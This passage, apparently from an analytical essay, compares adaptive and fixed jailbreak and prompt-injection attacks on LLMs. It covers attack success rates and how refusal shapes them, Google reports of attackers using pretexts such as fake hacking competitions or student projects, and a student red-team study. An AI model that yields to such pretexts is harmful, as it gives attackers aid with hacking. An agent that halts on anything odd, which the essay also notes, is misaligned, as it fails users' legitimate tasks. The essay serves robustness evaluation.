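| Search over many rewordings (TAP) | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |

(The PAIR runs covered only some of the requests.)

On Opus 4.8, the search succeeded on at least eight times as many requests as the fixed transformations did. It succeeded on 667 requests, while the transformations' 80 successes involved at most 80 different requests, or 1% of the total. Comparing the two success rates gives a factor of 50, but this overstates the difference because the transformations' rate is per attempt and Franco tried six on each request. The search could also send many prompts for each request.

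Adaptation doesn't explain everything in the table either. The persuasive rewording used no feedback from the target, yet it did nearly as well as the search against Fable 5.1. About half of the search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step, before it had much chance to learn from the replies. What the old transformations lacked may have been a plausible reason for the request, more than the ability to adapt. Attacks with such reasons could go into a fixed set, and a developer who had one would have noticed that Fable 5.1 was weaker than Fable 5 in this respect. (Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the size of that difference is uncertain.)

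Franco also cautions against confusing refusal with robustness. In the two attacks that all three models faced, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 24% and Opus 4.8 to 9%. An empty reply can never count as harmful, so the success rate is a product of two quantities:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{reply}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{reply}).$$

Franco's figures imply that the search succeeded in 8.52% of attempts against Opus 4.8 (84.1% drew a reply, and 10.13% of those replies were harmful) and 5.02% against Fable 5 (51.5% and 9.74%). The two models' replies were harmful about equally often, so nearly all of Fable 5's advantage against the search came from declining to engage. With the persuasive rewording, the success rates among attempts that drew a reply were 3.07% for Opus 4.8, 0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1, so refusal doesn't account for those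 differences.

This is a useful distinction, but refusing a harmful request is also a way of being safe. A developer who wants to know how much harmful material a model will produce should use the overall rate. Looking at the two factors separately is useful because a model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones, which the study didn't include.

The second factor is also hard to compare across models, because each model replied to a different set of prompts. Fable 5 may have declined the prompts it would have handled worst, in which case making it more willing to reply would raise its rate of harmful replies above 9.74%.

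For agents, He and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring whether the agent still completes the user's task under attack. An agent that stops work whenever it sees something odd will resist most injections, but it will complete few of the user's tasks.

### What recorded attackers did

The main opposing argument is that few real attackers behave like the ones in these tests. Apruzzese and colleagues developed it after industry participants at a 2022 seminar remarked that real attackers guess. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

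Their other evidence, the study of a commercial phishing detector, would have missed very successful adaptive attacks. The study sampled about 9,000 pages that the detector was unsure about, but such an attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless.

Their economic argument doesn't depend on that sample. An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, and a sensible defender will prioritize the most likely threats. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's time.

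Gradients are less central to the dispute than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on language models and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. In the anti-phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, the first- and third-placed teams worked from their own knowledge of phishing. They were attacking one particular detector with a limited number of queries, so they too were adapting their attacks to the defence, though by hand.

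Adapting an attack requires feedback, and some systems give very little. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, where the first of several layers block attacks that need many attempts, and the verdict isn't immediate. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* notes that outsiders normally can't query intrusion detectors at all. Chatbots, however, usually answer within seconds.

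Google's reports on the misuse of its Gemini models give the most direct evidence of how attackers use chatbots. According to TechTarget, the January 2025 report described attackers who tried basic, publicly available jailbreak prompts without success, and Google had seen no "original or persistent attempts" at prompt attacks. A fixed set of known jailbreaks would have imitated those attackers well.

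By November 2025, some attackers had begun adapting to the defence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked for help with a compromised system and was refused. The attacker then claimed to be in a hacking competition, received useful information, and reused the story for other tasks. An Iranian group posed as a student with a final project. These adaptations took only a sentence or two, and the pretexts were not original.

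Google (2026) said in February that it had not seen state-backed groups attack frontier models directly, although private companies often tried to copy its models by querying them. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using more automation and more pretexts, such as telling Gemini to act as a security expert. One group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws, and others had automated account creation to get round usage limits.

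The thousands of prompts were requests for help with hacking, not attempts to find a way past Gemini's safeguards. But a group that can send that many prompts could also search for a way past the safeguards, and a supply of fresh accounts makes that easier. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* described bad actors as shifting to autonomous attacks. The 2022 evidence about what attackers find worthwhile may therefore be going out of date.

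All of these reports cover only what Google detected, so they omit attackers who got past its safeguards unnoticed. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) instead uses logs of prompts collected from attackers' own computers. These logs can include requests that no AI company flagged, though they presumably over-represent attackers who were careless with their computers.

### A challenge with student attackers

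In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) recorded how people attack a model when they have little time and no special tools. They gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva 7B, a small Italian language model, and labelled the techniques in the resulting 1,364 dialogues. The impersonation and fiction category appeared in 696 of them (51%). It includes giving the model an innocent-sounding reason for the request, as the attackers in Google's reports did.

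The students aren't a sample of criminals, and their instructors set the goals. Still, the agreement with Google's reports is some evidence that people without special tools tend to start with a story. Many dialogues combined several techniques, so the 51% doesn't mean half of the attacks relied on impersonation or fiction alone.

Dialogues that used impersonation or fiction, the most common technique, succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for plain requests. The highest success rate, 23.5%, came from triggers that other researchers had found by automated search and that the students were allowed to copy. That is only 12 successes in 51 dialogues, so the lead over impersonation could be due to chance. But it shows that attackers can benefit from an expensive search they couldn't run themselves.

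### Whether a defence can be broken and how often it will be

Nasr and colleagues ask whether a determined attacker can break a defence. One genuine success proves that an attacker can, but a failed search is inconclusive. Apruzzese and colleagues ask which attacks a defender should expect, which requires evidence about attackers' habits and costs. A 95% success rate in a test with a large budget doesn't predict the share of real attacks that will succeed, and a 1% success rate on a fixed set doesn't show that a defence is hard to break.

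A simple calculation connects the two questions. Suppose that a share $q$ of attackers adapt and the rest use ready-made attacks. If adaptive attackers succeed at rate $a$ and the others at rate $s$, the overall success rate is

$$(1-q)\,s + q\,a.$$

For Spotlighting, $s$ is roughly 1% and $a$ roughly 95%. At those rates, if one attacker in 100 adapts ($q$ = 1%), the overall success rate is 1.9%, nearly twice the rate on the fixed set, and adaptive attackers account for about half of all successes. If one in ten adapts, the overall rate is 10.4%. Defenders can therefore rely on the 1% figure only if far fewer than one attacker in 100 adapts.

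This probably overstates the danger from people who adapt by hand, because the 95% comes from an automated search that could run for a long time. Someone who tries two or three stories and gives up will succeed less often. But $s$ may not stay at 1%. Once somebody publishes an adapted attack that works, including one found by a search, everyone else can use it ready-made, as the students did with the automated triggers, unless the developer fixes the weakness first.

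The acceptable rate also depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. A spam filter that lets through a few adapted messages is still useful. But one successful injection against an agent with access to a company's payments could do serious damage, so the company would want to know the worst case even if hardly anyone is likely to find it.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nasr and colleagues accept detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. They still disagree, largely about attackers' effort, which most of these studies measure poorly. If testers reported how the attack success rate rises with queries, hours of work and money spent, readers could find the rate for the attackers they expect and see how much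 effort it would take to break the defence.
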